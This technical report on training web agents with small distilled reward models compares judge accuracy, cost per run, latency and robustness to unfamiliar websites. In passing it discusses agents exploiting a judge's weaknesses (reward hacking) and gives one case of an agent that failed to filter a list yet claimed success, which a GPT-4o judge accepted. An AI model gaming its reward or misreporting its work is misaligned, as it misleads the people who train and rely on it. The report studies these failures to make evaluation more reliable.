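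Some large projects have trained agents successfully with a lenient judge. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that judged its own attempts at web tasks. On 300 attempts labeled by people, its verdicts had an F1 score of 83.8% and a fairly high rate of false successes. Training still raised its score on Online-Mind2Web from 83.7% to 88.2%, and manual inspection found no substantial reward hacking.

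The report's explanation is that a failed attempt usually contains many correct steps, and that the benefit of rewarding these outweighs the harm of rewarding the wrong ones. This is plausible but incomplete, because correctly rejected attempts contain correct steps too, and training makes those less likely. The judge was also large, with 230 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at a time. Without a run that used a better judge, we can't tell how much the false successes hurt the agent.

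### Does a judge go stale as the agent changes?

A judge's accuracy is measured on a particular set of attempts, but the agent's attempts change during training. As the agent succeeds more often, false successes make up a smaller share of the accepted attempts, but its remaining failures may become harder for the judge to recognize. In the earlier example, precision rises from 41% to 86% as the agent's success rate goes from 10% to 50%, if fail recall stays at 85%. If fail recall drops to 60%, precision reaches only 70%, and J falls from 0.80 to 0.55.

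Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. The study didn't involve training. They think the share of wrong answers caught probably also falls as a model improves during training, but that this has not yet been well measured.

Wang and colleagues compared every verdict during training with OSWorld's checks. Their trained judge agreed with the checks 81.4% of the time and the untrained one 77.8%. The trained judge's lead shrank from 4.2 points in the first half of training to 3.2 in the second. Its false-rejection rate was only 4.6%, so most of its errors were false successes. The agent changed fairly little in this experiment, however, so it was a mild test of whether the judge keeps its lead as the agent changes.

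OpenWebRL-Judge is partly protected against exploitation because it learned from attempts made during online training. But if those attempts came from agents rewarded by GPT-4.1, few of them would exploit weaknesses that only OpenWebRL-Judge has. An agent trained on OpenWebRL-Judge's verdicts is the first to be rewarded for exploiting those weaknesses. The stable run that Yang and colleagues report suggests that the agent didn't find a serious one, though longer training would give it more chances.

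Another approach is to keep training the judge along with the agent. In *RLAnything* (2026), a computer-using agent trained only on the step-by-step verdicts of such a judge did better than one trained on the results of hand-written checks. This shows that a judge can remain useful while the agent changes, though it doesn't show that a fixed judge would have become less useful.

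## How much money and time does a small reward model save?

In Yang and colleagues' project, the distilled judge replaces GPT-4.1, which costs about $545 per training run. A small judge would save thousands of dollars per run compared with the strongest commercial judges, but almost nothing compared with the cheapest ones. It saves little time in either case, because browsing takes much longer than judging.

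### The price of one training run

A typical run makes 43,200 judge calls, so each GPT-4.1 verdict costs about 1.3 cents. Sun and colleagues give the cost of judging their 1,019 test attempts with other models. They use list prices, or market rates from May 2026 for open models that have no list price. The table scales these costs to 43,200 calls.

| Judge | Cost per 1,000 verdicts | Cost of 43,200 verdicts | Multiple of OS-Shepherd-9B |
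|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $84 | $3,650 | 63 |
| GPT-5.5 | $45 | $1,930 | 33 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | $20 | $860 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 (Yang and colleagues) | $13 | $545 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | $7.80 | $340 | 6 |
| GPT-5-mini | $2.10 | $92 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.00 | $86 | 1.5 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.30 | $58 | 1 |

The GPT-4.1 row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Sun and colleagues gave their judges five screenshots and all of the agent's reasoning, while Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 three screenshots and no reasoning, so the other judges would probably cost less with the shorter input. Sun and colleagues also round the cost of Opus 4.8 up to about $100 in one place, which would bring its bill to $4,200, but the more exact figure of $86 fits better with their estimate of $4,000 for 51,200 calls.

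The claim that OS-Shepherd costs 30 to 60 times less than commercial judges is true of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but not of commercial judges in general. Choosing OS-Shepherd-9B over Gemini 3 Flash would save $28 per run. The two are about equally accurate on ordinary attempts, but OS-Shepherd catches more of the hard failures, which is a much better reason to choose it than the price.

The cost of the judge should also be compared with the cost of computing. Yang and colleagues' main run took about 300 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200s. GPT-4.1's verdicts added $1.82 per GPU-hour, while GPT-5.5's would add $6.40 and Opus 4.8's about $12. At an assumed price of $5 per GPU-hour, computing costs $1,500. GPT-4.1 then accounts for about a quarter of the total, and Opus 4.8 would account for 70%.

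Other design choices can affect cost as much as the choice of judge. When Yang and colleagues let the agent see its two latest screenshots instead of one, a run went from about 240 GPU hours to 400. At $5 per GPU hour, the extra screenshot adds about $800, more than all of GPT-4.1's verdicts cost, and it didn't make the agent consistently better.

### When does distillation pay for itself?

A laboratory that distills its own judge pays for the labels and the training once, and then for hosting the judge during each run:

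runs to break even = (labels + training) / (large judge's bill per run − hosting per run)

At GPT-4.1's rate, labels for 12,500 attempts cost $158. The other costs rest on assumptions. If training the student takes 50 GPU hours at $5 an hour, it costs $250. If the agent trains for 300 GPU hours on eight GPUs, the run lasts 37.5 hours, and reserving a ninth GPU for the judge costs $188.

| Teacher that the student replaces | Labels | Saving per run | Runs to break even |
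|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1,055 | $3,460 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | $557 | $1,740 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | $158 | $358 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $25 | −$102 | Never |

If the teacher is GPT-4.1, the student pays for itself early in the second run. With an expensive teacher, it does so within the first run, because the student's 12,500 training labels cost 29% as much as the 43,200 verdicts it replaces, whatever the price per verdict. With a cheap teacher, renting the GPU costs more than the verdicts the student replaces.

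Hosting is the least certain of these costs. The run needs only about one verdict every three seconds, so a GPU reserved for an 8-billion-parameter judge would probably be idle most of the time. If several runs share the GPU, or if it does other work between verdicts, the cost per run could fall toward the $58 in the first table. That figure is a market rate for a model of that size, not a measured hosting cost, and Sun and colleagues give the untrained Qwen3.5-9B the same price.

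The labels can also cost more or less than $158. A laboratory that has already done one run with GPT-4.1 has more than enough verdicts. A laboratory starting from nothing must also collect the attempts. That would take about 70 GPU hours at the pace of Yang and colleagues' run and raise the break-even point to about two runs.

OS-Shepherd was a much larger investment. Sun and colleagues collected 321,631 verdicts from strong judges, which would cost about $14,300 at GPT-5.5's average rate, and trained on 32 H200 GPUs. A single laboratory would have to use OS-Shepherd instead of GPT-5.5 for about eight runs to recover the cost of the labels alone. But the models are public, so other groups pay only for hosting, and the investment makes sense if enough of them use the judge.

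### How design changes the number of calls

Yang and colleagues' program avoids the cost of calling the judge when the agent runs out of steps, exceeds its context limit, hits a browser error or never gives a final answer. These attempts get no reward. If the agent repeatedly writes commands that the browser can't read, the reward is −1.

They collected about 54,000 attempts but made only 43,200 judge calls. If both figures describe the same run, these rules handled a fifth of the attempts and saved about $136, or $900 at Opus 4.8's rate. But the rules sometimes make errors, such as giving no reward to an agent that completes the task on its last allowed step and has no step left to say so.

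Many of the remaining verdicts are still wasted. The main run trains on 48 groups of five attempts in each of its 90 rounds, for a total of 21,600 attempts. So at least half of the 43,200 verdicts apparently went to attempts that training didn't use, mostly because all five attempts in the group had the same reward. The program usually has to pay for these verdicts anyway, because the rewards can't be compared without them.

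WebJudge makes a separate call for every screenshot, so 43,200 attempts with ten screenshots each take about 518,000 calls. If WebJudge-7B rates the screenshots, only 86,400 calls still go to a commercial model.

The bill falls by a smaller proportion than the number of calls to the large model. The final call still goes to that model and is probably the most expensive, since it includes all the selected screenshots. The laboratory also has to run the 7-billion-parameter model once per screenshot. WebJudge-7B therefore saves the most with agents that take a very large number of steps, such as OpenAI's Operator, which Xue and colleagues found could spend up to 44 minutes on a difficult task.

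*WebGym* has a similar cost structure. Its judge, GPT-4o, first selects the relevant screenshots and then checks each group of criteria separately. If a task asks which foods a diet excludes and why, the judge checks the foods and the reasons in turn. This makes the verdicts more precise, but the cost rises with both the complexity of the task and the length of the attempt.

The cost of a judge also depends on how much text it writes. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives recent costs for a related problem, in which an agent tries out a generated web page and GPT-5.6 Terra judges how well it works. Judging the individual steps costs 15.5 cents per page, and the overall assessment costs 3.6 cents. The token counts imply prices of roughly $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million written, so the text the judge writes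 accounts for about half of the cost, although it is only 12 to 15% of the tokens.

By that measure, WebRL's reward model is the cheapest design because it generates no text. A distilled judge that generates an explanation saves less, but a paragraph from an 8-billion-parameter model costs very little.

Low prices also make more elaborate designs affordable. SeekJudge-9B makes two calls per step of an attempt to write its timeline, so a ten-step attempt takes 20 calls, followed by up to eight rounds of questions. Making that many calls to a large commercial model would be hard to justify for training, but Wan and colleagues report that their system is hundreds of times cheaper than a large proprietary model.

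### How long does training wait for a verdict?

The agent looks at a page, chooses an action and waits for the browser many times per attempt, but the judge usually runs only once, at the end. *WebGym* gives the fullest timings. Its system collected 1,800 attempts in 30 minutes, using 128 CPUs for the browsers and 24 H100 GPUs for the agent. The attempts averaged 13.2 steps and, with 256 browsers running at once, a little over four minutes each.

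A ten-second verdict adds about 4% to that time if the browser stays reserved until the verdict arrives. If the browser moves on to the next task, the delay mostly disappears. Training still has to wait for the last verdicts of each round before updating the agent. Over 90 rounds, a ten-second wait adds up to 15 minutes. Even a two-minute wait, the limit that Yang and colleagues set for the judge in evaluation, would add only three hours.

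Better scheduling of the browsers saves far more time. In an older design, all the browsers wait at every step until the slowest one has finished. With 64 CPUs, 1,800 attempts took 264 minutes this way, but only 48.6 minutes when each browser proceeded at its own pace. At those rates, 54,000 attempts would take five and a half days with the older design and one day with the newer one. Adding CPUs beyond about 128 hardly helped, because the GPUs running the agent had become the bottleneck.

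*WebGym*'s system finishes one attempt per second on average. A judge that needs one call per attempt has to handle 60 calls a minute, while one that rates every screenshot has to handle about 900. A commercial service may reject some of the 900 because it limits how much a customer can send per minute. A self-hosted judge has no such limit, but it needs GPUs. If it is too slow, finished attempts pile up, and if it shares the agent's GPUs, it slows down the agent.

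*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) measured how much time and compute a large local judge adds to training. The agent uses a search tool instead of a browser, and the judge is GPT-oss-120B, an open model that fits on one H100 GPU. Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs with the judge and 8.8 hours on four without it. That is 33% more time but 66% more GPU hours, because of the fifth GPU. A small outcome reward model for a web agent should add much less, because the large judge evaluates every round of the search, and a search tool usually responds faster than a live website, which leaves less waiting time for the judge to run in.

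Wan and colleagues have SeekJudge describe the earlier steps while the browser carries out an action and the agent's GPUs are idle. Only the final questions and the verdict remain when the attempt ends. OpenWebRL-Judge can't work ahead in this way because it reads the whole record in one call, but it also has less to do at the end.

A judge that fails to answer is a bigger problem than a slow one. If the judge times out, Yang and colleagues can exclude the attempt from the update. This is safer than counting it as a failure, which would penalize the agent for a network problem. But it discards several minutes of browsing over a verdict that costs about a cent, so retrying the call would usually be better. If long records are more likely to time out, the excluded attempts may not be a random sample.

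### Can another group repeat the experiment?

A provider can change or withdraw a commercial judge, so a group that repeats the experiment later may get different rewards. Xue and colleagues reduce this risk by naming the exact version of GPT-4o they used, from November 20, 2024. This protects against an unannounced update but not against the model's removal. WebJudge's results also still varied slightly between identical runs, so the verdicts aren't fully repeatable.

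The exact versions of some judges in OSReward are harder to identify. Sun and colleagues list the name they used to call each model, but only a few include a date. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which generated most of the reasoning in OS-Shepherd's training data, is listed as a "preview". If Google withdraws it, nobody will be able to generate that data again in the same way. But Sun and colleagues have published the data and the trained models, so other groups won't need to.

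A laboratory can store a small judge's exact parameters and run the judge again years later. If it scores old and new agents with the same judge, a difference in their scores can't come from a change in the judge. Small numerical differences between machines can still reverse a close verdict, and the judge still has whatever flaws it had when it was stored.

Changes to the websites are a larger obstacle to repeating this kind of training. The WebVoyager benchmark originally had 643 tasks. Other researchers removed those that were no longer feasible and updated those with outdated information, leaving 595 in the version that Yang and colleagues use. Another group could use the same judge, tasks and code and still get different pages. Storing the judge makes the experiment easier to check, but another group can reproduce the verdicts exactly only if the trajectories are stored too.

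### Do the savings decide what academic groups can do?

A group that has 300 hours of B200 time can usually afford $545 for a single run. But research takes many runs. Yang and colleagues describe more than a dozen besides the main one, with different judges, step limits, starting points and training settings. The table shows what 15 full-length runs would cost with each judge. Computing would add $22,500 at the assumed $5 an hour.

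| Judge | Verdicts for 15 runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $54,700 |
| GPT-5.5 | $28,900 |
| GPT-4.1 | $8,200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $1,300 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $900 |

With the two strongest judges, the verdicts would cost more than the computing, and many academic groups would have to run fewer experiments or choose a weaker judge. A good small judge changes what these groups can afford. With GPT-4.1, the verdicts add about a third to the bill, which is unwelcome but manageable. Gemini 3 Flash is cheap enough that price is not a reason to train a small judge.

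The saving can matter especially to university groups, because many of them use shared GPUs without paying by the hour but pay cash for a commercial judge. For such a group, the $8,200 for GPT-4.1 may be the project's largest expense, and hosting a small judge may cost nothing extra.

Sun and colleagues argue that frontier judges are too expensive for training, which may involve millions of verdicts. A million verdicts would cost about $84,000 with Opus 4.8 and $1,300 with OS-Shepherd-9B, so they are right that most academic groups couldn't afford a frontier judge at that scale. But a million verdicts would cover 23 training runs like Yang and colleagues', and a group that could afford the GPUs for that many runs would already have a large budget.

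A small judge also replaces only one of the paid services that this research depends on. Yang and colleagues still use GPT-4o and o4-mini as judges for official benchmark scores, and they rent browsers from a company whose service solves CAPTCHAs. They attributed 51 of the 100 agent failures they examined to blocked access and other problems with the environment. A group training on live websites may find reliable access harder to get than affordable verdicts.

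## Do small reward models work on unfamiliar websites and agents?

Small reward models still work on websites and agents unlike those in their training data, though probably less well. In these cases, OpenWebRL-Judge-8B is about as accurate as a prompted GPT-4o, accepting fewer failures but rejecting more successes. The available tests change the websites, tasks and agents at once, so they can't show how much an unfamiliar website alone lowers accuracy.

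### Five kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the attempts a judge learned from and those it has to judge. For web agents, there are at least five kinds.

| What changes | Example | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| The website | A judge trained on shops and travel sites has to read a business database | AgentRewardBench, where tasks and agents change too |
| The type of task | A judge trained on lookups has to judge a change to a record | AgentRewardBench |
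| The agent | The new agent has different actions, and its log records less | WebJudge-7B's test on three new agents |
| The policy during training | The agent learns to finish in fewer steps | The training runs with distilled judges |
| The site over time | A shop moves its filters into a pop-up menu | None |

A judge's training data can cover many sites but only a narrow range of tasks. Sun and colleagues collected web attempts using a pool of about 32,000 instructions, about 65% of which fall into the twenty most common types of task. Most of these types involve reading articles, looking up facts such as prices or opening hours, or shopping. Such data probably gives a judge fewer examples of tasks that require a lasting change, such as editing a customer's record.

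A changing policy can make judging easier in some ways. Over 80 rounds of training, Yang and colleagues' agent went from averaging 14.0 steps per attempt on Online-Mind2Web to 8.9, so three screenshots came to cover about a third of an average attempt, up from about a fifth.

Changes to websites over time have been studied least. Xue and colleagues plan to replace tasks in Online-Mind2Web as they go out of date, which will keep the benchmark usable, but scores from different years will be based on different tasks. A judge handles such changes better than a stored reference answer does, because it reads the page as it was during the attempt. But it still learned what a completed order looks like from older pages. None of the projects discussed here seems to have tested one judge on the same site at two different dates.

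### What did each study hold out?

WebRL held out no websites, since its five training sites were also its test sites.

Xue and colleagues trained WebJudge-7B on screenshots of attempts by SeeAct, Browser Use and Claude Computer Use 3.5. They tested it on those agents and on three that were not in its training data: Agent-E, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and Operator. The table shows average agreement with human labels.

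| Agents | WebJudge-7B with a large model | o4-mini at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Three used in training | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| Three held out | 86.0% | 84.1% |

WebJudge-7B's agreement is 2 points lower on the new agents than on those in its training data. The agreement of o4-mini, which had no such training, is also lower, by 3 points. The new agents' attempts are therefore probably harder to judge, and there is no sign that WebJudge-7B depends on the agents it was trained on.

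This was a fairly easy test, however. All six agents attempted the same 300 tasks on the same 136 websites, so WebJudge-7B had already been trained on other agents' screenshots of these tasks. The training data also included both screenshot formats used in the test. Agent-E takes full-page screenshots, as SeeAct does, while Operator and Claude 3.7 capture only the visible part of the page, as Browser Use and Claude 3.5 do.

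Yang and colleagues tested their judge on 500 attempts that came from the same process as its training data, and presumably from many of the same websites. They also excluded little-visited and unstable sites when selecting tasks, so the judge has probably seen few such sites.

On OSReward, OS-Shepherd judged agents from model families that had also supplied its training attempts.

None of these projects appears to report a test that withholds whole websites from a reward model's training and keeps everything else the same. Researchers could, for example, train a reward model on attempts from 100 of Online-Mind2Web's 136 websites, then compare its accuracy on the other 36 with its accuracy on new attempts from the first 100, using the same agents for both. An agent's success on new websites doesn't show that its reward model works there, because the agent can learn transferable skills from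 a reward model that is much less accurate on unfamiliar websites.

### How do the judges do on AgentRewardBench?

AgentRewardBench, the benchmark by Lù and colleagues, allows a comparison of OpenWebRL-Judge and WebJudge-7B on human labels. Its 1,302 attempts come from agents built on four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. They worked on 351 tasks from five benchmarks:

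- WebArena, with self-hosted versions of common kinds of website (100 tasks)
- VisualWebArena, with similar sites and tasks that depend on images (100)
- AssistantBench, with questions for the open web (33)
- WorkArena, with basic tasks on the business platform ServiceNow (18)
- WorkArena++, with longer ServiceNow tasks made up of several parts (100)

Six web-agent researchers reviewed the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning from each attempt. They recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop.

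Lù and colleagues reserved 196 attempts for developing judges and used the other 1,106 for testing. Their published percentages imply that 295 of these test attempts succeeded. The last two columns of the table are calculated from that count, assuming the later papers used the same test attempts.

| Judge | Precision | Success recall | Fail recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with the last screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% | 86% | 85% |
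| OpenWebRL-Judge-8B | 72.8% | 72.5% | 90% | 85% |
| OpenWebRL-Judge-4B | 73.2% | 67.0% | 91% | 85% |
| WebJudge-7B with a large model | 75.7% | 58.0% | 93% | 84% |
| The benchmarks' own checks | 83.8% | 55.9% | 96% | 85% |
| Always "fail" | – | 0% | 100% | 73% |

The judges are almost equally accurate and differ mainly in strictness. GPT-4o correctly labels 237 of the 295 successes but also labels 111 failures as successes. OpenWebRL-Judge-8B correctly labels 214 successes and mislabels 80 failures, while WebJudge-7B correctly labels 171 successes and mislabels 55 failures.

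The best judge for training depends on the method. WebJudge-7B has the highest precision of the model judges, which matters most if the agent imitates accepted attempts. For GRPO, the sum of the two recalls minus one (J) is more relevant, and the order is reversed: 0.67 for GPT-4o, 0.63 for OpenWebRL-Judge-8B and 0.51 for WebJudge-7B.

Yang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge has the highest F1 score and recall among the judges built specifically for web agents. They write that it is the best overall on both measures, but in their own table GPT-4o, now an old model, has higher recall and an F1 score of 73.7% to their judge's 72.7%. The table doesn't include GPT-4.1, the teacher of OpenWebRL-Judge, so we can't tell whether OpenWebRL-Judge loses more accuracy on unfamiliar attempts than its teacher does.

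The judge's F1 score fell from 92.1% on familiar attempts to 72.7% on AgentRewardBench, but this drop overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. The first score measures agreement with GPT-4.1, while the second measures agreement with human experts. F1 also falls when successes are rarer, and GPT-4.1 accepted roughly 65% of the familiar attempts, while the experts accepted 27% of those in AgentRewardBench. If AgentRewardBench had a 65% success rate and the judge's recall on successes and on failures stayed the same, its F1 score would be about 82%, so the lower success rate alone could account for about half of the drop.

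### Why do the scores vary between benchmarks?

The next table shows each judge's precision by benchmark. The first two columns of numbers again come from working backward from published percentages.

| Benchmark | Test attempts | Successes | GPT-4o | WebJudge-7B | OpenWebRL-Judge-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 108 | 8 | 77.8% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| VisualWebArena | 276 | 79 | 60.7% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
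| WebArena | 310 | 119 | 69.9% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| WorkArena | 64 | 37 | 93.8% | 100.0% | 82.9% |
| WorkArena++ | 348 | 52 | 59.6% | 70.0% | 74.2% |

Much of this variation comes from differences in the agents' success rates rather than in how well the judges understand the sites. GPT-4o caught about 93% of the failures on WorkArena and 94% on WorkArena++, yet its precision was 93.8% on the first and 59.6% on the second, mainly because the agents' success rate was 58% on WorkArena but only 15% on WorkArena++. GPT-4o also recognized a smaller share of the successes on WorkArena++.

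Some of the samples are very small. AssistantBench has only eight successes, so one changed verdict could shift a judge's precision by 10 points or more. OpenWebRL-Judge-8B has the lowest precision on WorkArena, but only 27 of the 64 attempts there failed. The judge apparently accepted six or seven of those, compared with two for GPT-4o.

WebJudge-7B's result on WorkArena++ is the clearest sign of a problem. The success rates that Xue and colleagues report imply that it accepted 20 attempts, 14 of them correctly, and missed 38 of the 52 real successes. Its 70% precision doesn't reflect those misses, because precision covers only the attempts a judge accepts. On WebArena's more ordinary sites, it missed only 33 of 119 successes. GPT-4o missed 24 of the 52 on WorkArena++ and 12 of the 119 on WebArena, so WorkArena++'s longer ServiceNow tasks are hard for a large judge too.

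An agent trained on these verdicts would rarely be rewarded for failing, but it would also not be rewarded for most of its successes. If it succeeds only 15% of the time, many groups of five attempts would contain a success but receive no reward.

### Is OpenWebRL-Judge's score a lower bound?

Yang and colleagues think their judge's score on AgentRewardBench should count as a lower bound, partly because some of the recorded actions don't exist in their own system. That system has 13 browser actions and requires the agent to end with an answer, so they had to convert unsupported actions into rough equivalents.

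An unfamiliar action can mislead a judge. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, an agent had to find the driving time from an animal shelter in Pittsburgh to a park. The answer was on the screen, but the agent's last action was one that reports the task as impossible. A prompted GPT-4o judge detected the driving time but missed the meaning of that action, and marked the attempt as successful.

The other reason is that AgentRewardBench's logs lack the browser messages that OpenWebRL-Judge normally reads after every action. They provide only part of that information, such as changes of web address, error messages and fragments of the accessibility tree (a text outline of the page). If a click on a filter had no effect, the judge may have to infer this from its three screenshots.

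The missing messages could well matter. When Yang and colleagues trained an agent without them, its success rate was 5 to 8 points lower on each of three benchmarks. But that experiment measured how much the messages help the agent. The researchers don't report removing them from the judge's own 500 test attempts, which would show how much the judge depends on them.

The score is also a lower bound only for someone who can supply the usual messages. A group judging its own agent's logs without those messages should expect results closer to the published figures. The results could be worse if its agent is much stronger than those of early 2025, whose failures may be easier to recognize.

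### OS-Shepherd on three older benchmarks

Sun and colleagues tested OS-Shepherd on attempts from WebArena, OSWorld and AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks on Android phones. Each benchmark's own checks, instead of people, provided the correct verdicts. On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, the OS-Shepherd models agreed with the checks more often than any other open judge. On WebArena, they were about as accurate as the frontier judges, the best of which agreed with the checks roughly 84% of the time. The OS-Shepherd models beat Qwen3.5-397B on all three benchmarks, though it has about 44 times as many parameters as the smaller of them.

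Results on three benchmarks are good evidence that OS-Shepherd's greater strictness carries over to new tasks. On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, where most attempts succeeded, the typical general Qwen judge accepted almost everything, while OS-Shepherd-9B caught far more of the failures. On WebArena, where most attempts failed, the untrained Qwen3.5-9B did worse than a judge that always answers "fail", but OS-Shepherd-9B, the same model after training, did not.

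There is less evidence that training made the 9-billion-parameter model better at telling successes from failures. On OSReward, training raised its balanced accuracy by 6.9 points. On the three older benchmarks, Sun and colleagues describe balanced accuracy as roughly flat, because the model caught more failures but recognized fewer successes. J would then be roughly flat too, though a stricter judge could still be better for training.

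Using WebArena's checks as the standard may also favor strict judges. On AgentRewardBench's 310 WebArena attempts, the original checks missed 55 of the 119 that experts labeled successes and accepted 17 that experts labeled failures. A judge that always agreed with the experts would match these checks on only 77% of attempts, and one that always answered "fail" would match them on 74%. Sun and colleagues' best judges reached about 84%, so their attempts or their version of the checks must have been different. But if those checks also missed many successes, a judge that missed the same ones would have looked more accurate than it was.

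The websites weren't new to OS-Shepherd either. Its training data includes attempts that Sun and colleagues collected on WebArena's self-hosted sites with an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash, though it contains no tasks or attempts from the three test sets. The phone data likewise came from a project built around AndroidWorld's environment. The test therefore shows that OS-Shepherd can handle new tasks, but not how well it does on new websites.

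### How might a judge fail on a new website?

Researchers have documented most of the errors below, mainly in large prompted judges. The claim that small judges make them more often on unfamiliar sites is an inference.

A judge may not recognize the signs that a task is complete on an unfamiliar website. Shops usually show a thank-you message and an order number after a purchase, but a business database may return the user to the same form after saving a record. A judge trained mostly on shops could reject a successful save because the page doesn't confirm it. This example is invented, but Sun and colleagues found that judges reject some successes because the final page doesn't clearly confirm them.

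The successes that WebJudge-7B missed on WorkArena++ fit this explanation, though Xue and colleagues don't analyze them. Another possible cause is that 21 of the 100 WorkArena++ tasks are in a category for infeasible requests. If the right response is to report that a request is impossible, the screenshots may show nothing that looks like success.

The last screenshots may also lack the evidence needed to judge an attempt, especially a long one. When Xue and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the last screenshot, it agreed with people on 84.7% of SeeAct's attempts but only 71.7% of Operator's, which are often much longer.

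A new site could make this worse by showing information in an unexpected place. Suppose a hotel site asks for the dates on its first page and then shows only rooms and prices. If the agent entered the wrong month, the last three screenshots would look the same as in a successful attempt. OpenWebRL-Judge could still catch the mistake from the browser's record of what the agent typed, but many other systems' logs lack this record.

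Judges can also wrongly conclude that a filter was applied. In one WorkArena++ attempt, an agent had to filter a list by a unique ID. It failed several times and then claimed to have succeeded, although no filter was active. The GPT-4o judge repeated the claim and accepted the attempt. Agents often make such mistakes. Xue and colleagues found that filtering and sorting errors made up 57.7% of Operator's failures.

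An unfamiliar site could also mislead a small judge because websites' filters work differently. Some update the results as soon as the user ticks a box, while others, such as the dentist directory in the earlier example, also require a click on "Apply". A judge trained mainly on sites that update at once might treat a ticked box as proof that the filter is active. Under WebJudge's instructions, an unconfirmed filter counts as a failure, but the judge still has to detect that the site requires confirmation.

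Blocked pages can lead judges to wrongly accept or wrongly reject an attempt. Sun and colleagues instruct judges to reject an attempt if a CAPTCHA, login page or similar obstacle permanently stops the agent. Judges sometimes apply this rule even when the agent got past the obstacle. The rule played a part in only about 0.6% of wrong verdicts, but Sun and colleagues had removed persistently blocked attempts from the benchmark, so the figure is weak evidence about sites where blocks are common.

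A small judge may also make the opposite error and accept an answer it should reject, though this is an inference. For example, an airline's site might block the agent, which then answers with a fare from a search engine's preview. The fare looks plausible but may be out of date. A small judge may have had little practice with such cases, because Sun and colleagues also filtered blocked attempts out of the training data, and Yang and colleagues' system can blacklist sites that it repeatedly fails to reach. Agents on the open web often run into such obstacles. A keyword search of the trained OpenWebRL agent's reasoning on Online-Mind2Web found mentions of a CAPTCHA, denied access or a similar block in 23.7% of its steps.

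## How can a small reward model be made more reliable?

Researchers have tried giving the judge written criteria, letting it inspect the environment after the agent's attempt, combining its verdict with other signals, and sending doubtful cases to a larger judge. None of the studies below tests its remedy on a trained small judge that scores web tasks during agent training.

| Remedy | Error it mainly addresses | Extra cost | Small judge? | Websites? | Agent training? |
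|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria written for each task | Successes rejected over misread requirements | Slight | Yes, untrained | Stored attempts only | Yes, on phones |
| Separate process and outcome scores | Failures accepted on unsupported claims | Dozens of calls per attempt | No | Stored attempts only | No |
| Inspecting the environment afterwards | Evidence missing from the record | Extra steps after some or all attempts | Yes, trained | A small test | Yes, on desktops |
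| Penalties for useless steps | Wasted actions, not wrong verdicts | Slight | Not shown | Yes | Yes, but never separately |
| Larger judge for uncertain cases | Mistakes the small judge is unsure about | About a tenth of the large judge's bill, if it checks 10% | Yes, on text | No | Yes, for chat models |

### Written success criteria

A judge that receives only an instruction has to work out for itself what counts as success. It may overlook a requirement or invent one. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, write the criteria down first:

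1. A model assigns the instruction to one of eight types, such as finding information, editing something or deleting something.
2. The system looks up a fixed checklist for that type, which includes common mistakes.
3. A model adds up to two checks for the specific instruction, or none if it has nothing reliable to add.
4. The judge receives the combined criteria and up to ten screenshots, chosen from the start, the end and the moments around important actions.

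In one of their examples, an agent had to add text at the top of a note but put it below the existing content. Other judges accepted the attempt because the text itself was right, but the added check on placement caught the mistake. For the dentist task, a similar check might be whether the search used zip code 98011.

Xiong and colleagues tested the method on 1,409 stored attempts from desktops, phones and websites. The table compares it with ZeroGUI, a judge that reads the last ten screenshots without such criteria. Both methods use the same small general models, which were not trained as judges. The fail recalls are calculated from the published precision and recall.

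| Judge | Accuracy | Success recall | Fail recall | Accuracy on web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, ZeroGUI | 82.0% | 80.0% | 84% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, written criteria | 84.1% | 85.9% | 82% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ZeroGUI | 83.3% | 81.9% | 85% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, written criteria | 84.0% | 85.9% | 82% | 81.6% |

With small models, the criteria mainly reduce false rejections but slightly increase false successes. This is disappointing for training, because judges already accept too many unfinished tasks. The web gains are also small. Judging from the percentages, there were 190 web attempts, so the 8-billion-parameter judge got about six more right and the 4-billion-parameter judge about two more.

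Larger models gained more on the web tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, went from 87.9% to 94.7%. The two methods also choose screenshots differently, so the criteria may not explain the whole gain. In a cleaner test, removing the criteria from a judge built on a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered its accuracy from 86.9% to 81.5%. Perhaps a small model can read a checklist but often can't find the evidence on the screen.

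The method uses about 19,100 tokens per attempt, only slightly more than the 16,600 used by a simple judge that makes one call. Since the criteria depend only on the instruction, a laboratory could write them once per task and reuse them. Having a large model write them for Yang and colleagues' 2,200 tasks would cost about $28 if each set cost as much as a GPT-4.1 verdict.

The evidence from agent training is thin. An 8-billion-parameter phone agent succeeded on 19.7% of tasks before training and 23.9% after training with this judge, which was again Qwen3-VL-8B. With the best rival judge, it reached 23.1%. The benchmark seems to have 117 tasks, so the results with the two judges differ by one task.

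A related method is to write the success criteria when creating the task. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro explores a website, proposes a task and notes what success should look like, such as a repository containing a new file with a certain name. Gemini 3 Pro also serves as the judge and sees this hint, but the agent attempting the task doesn't.

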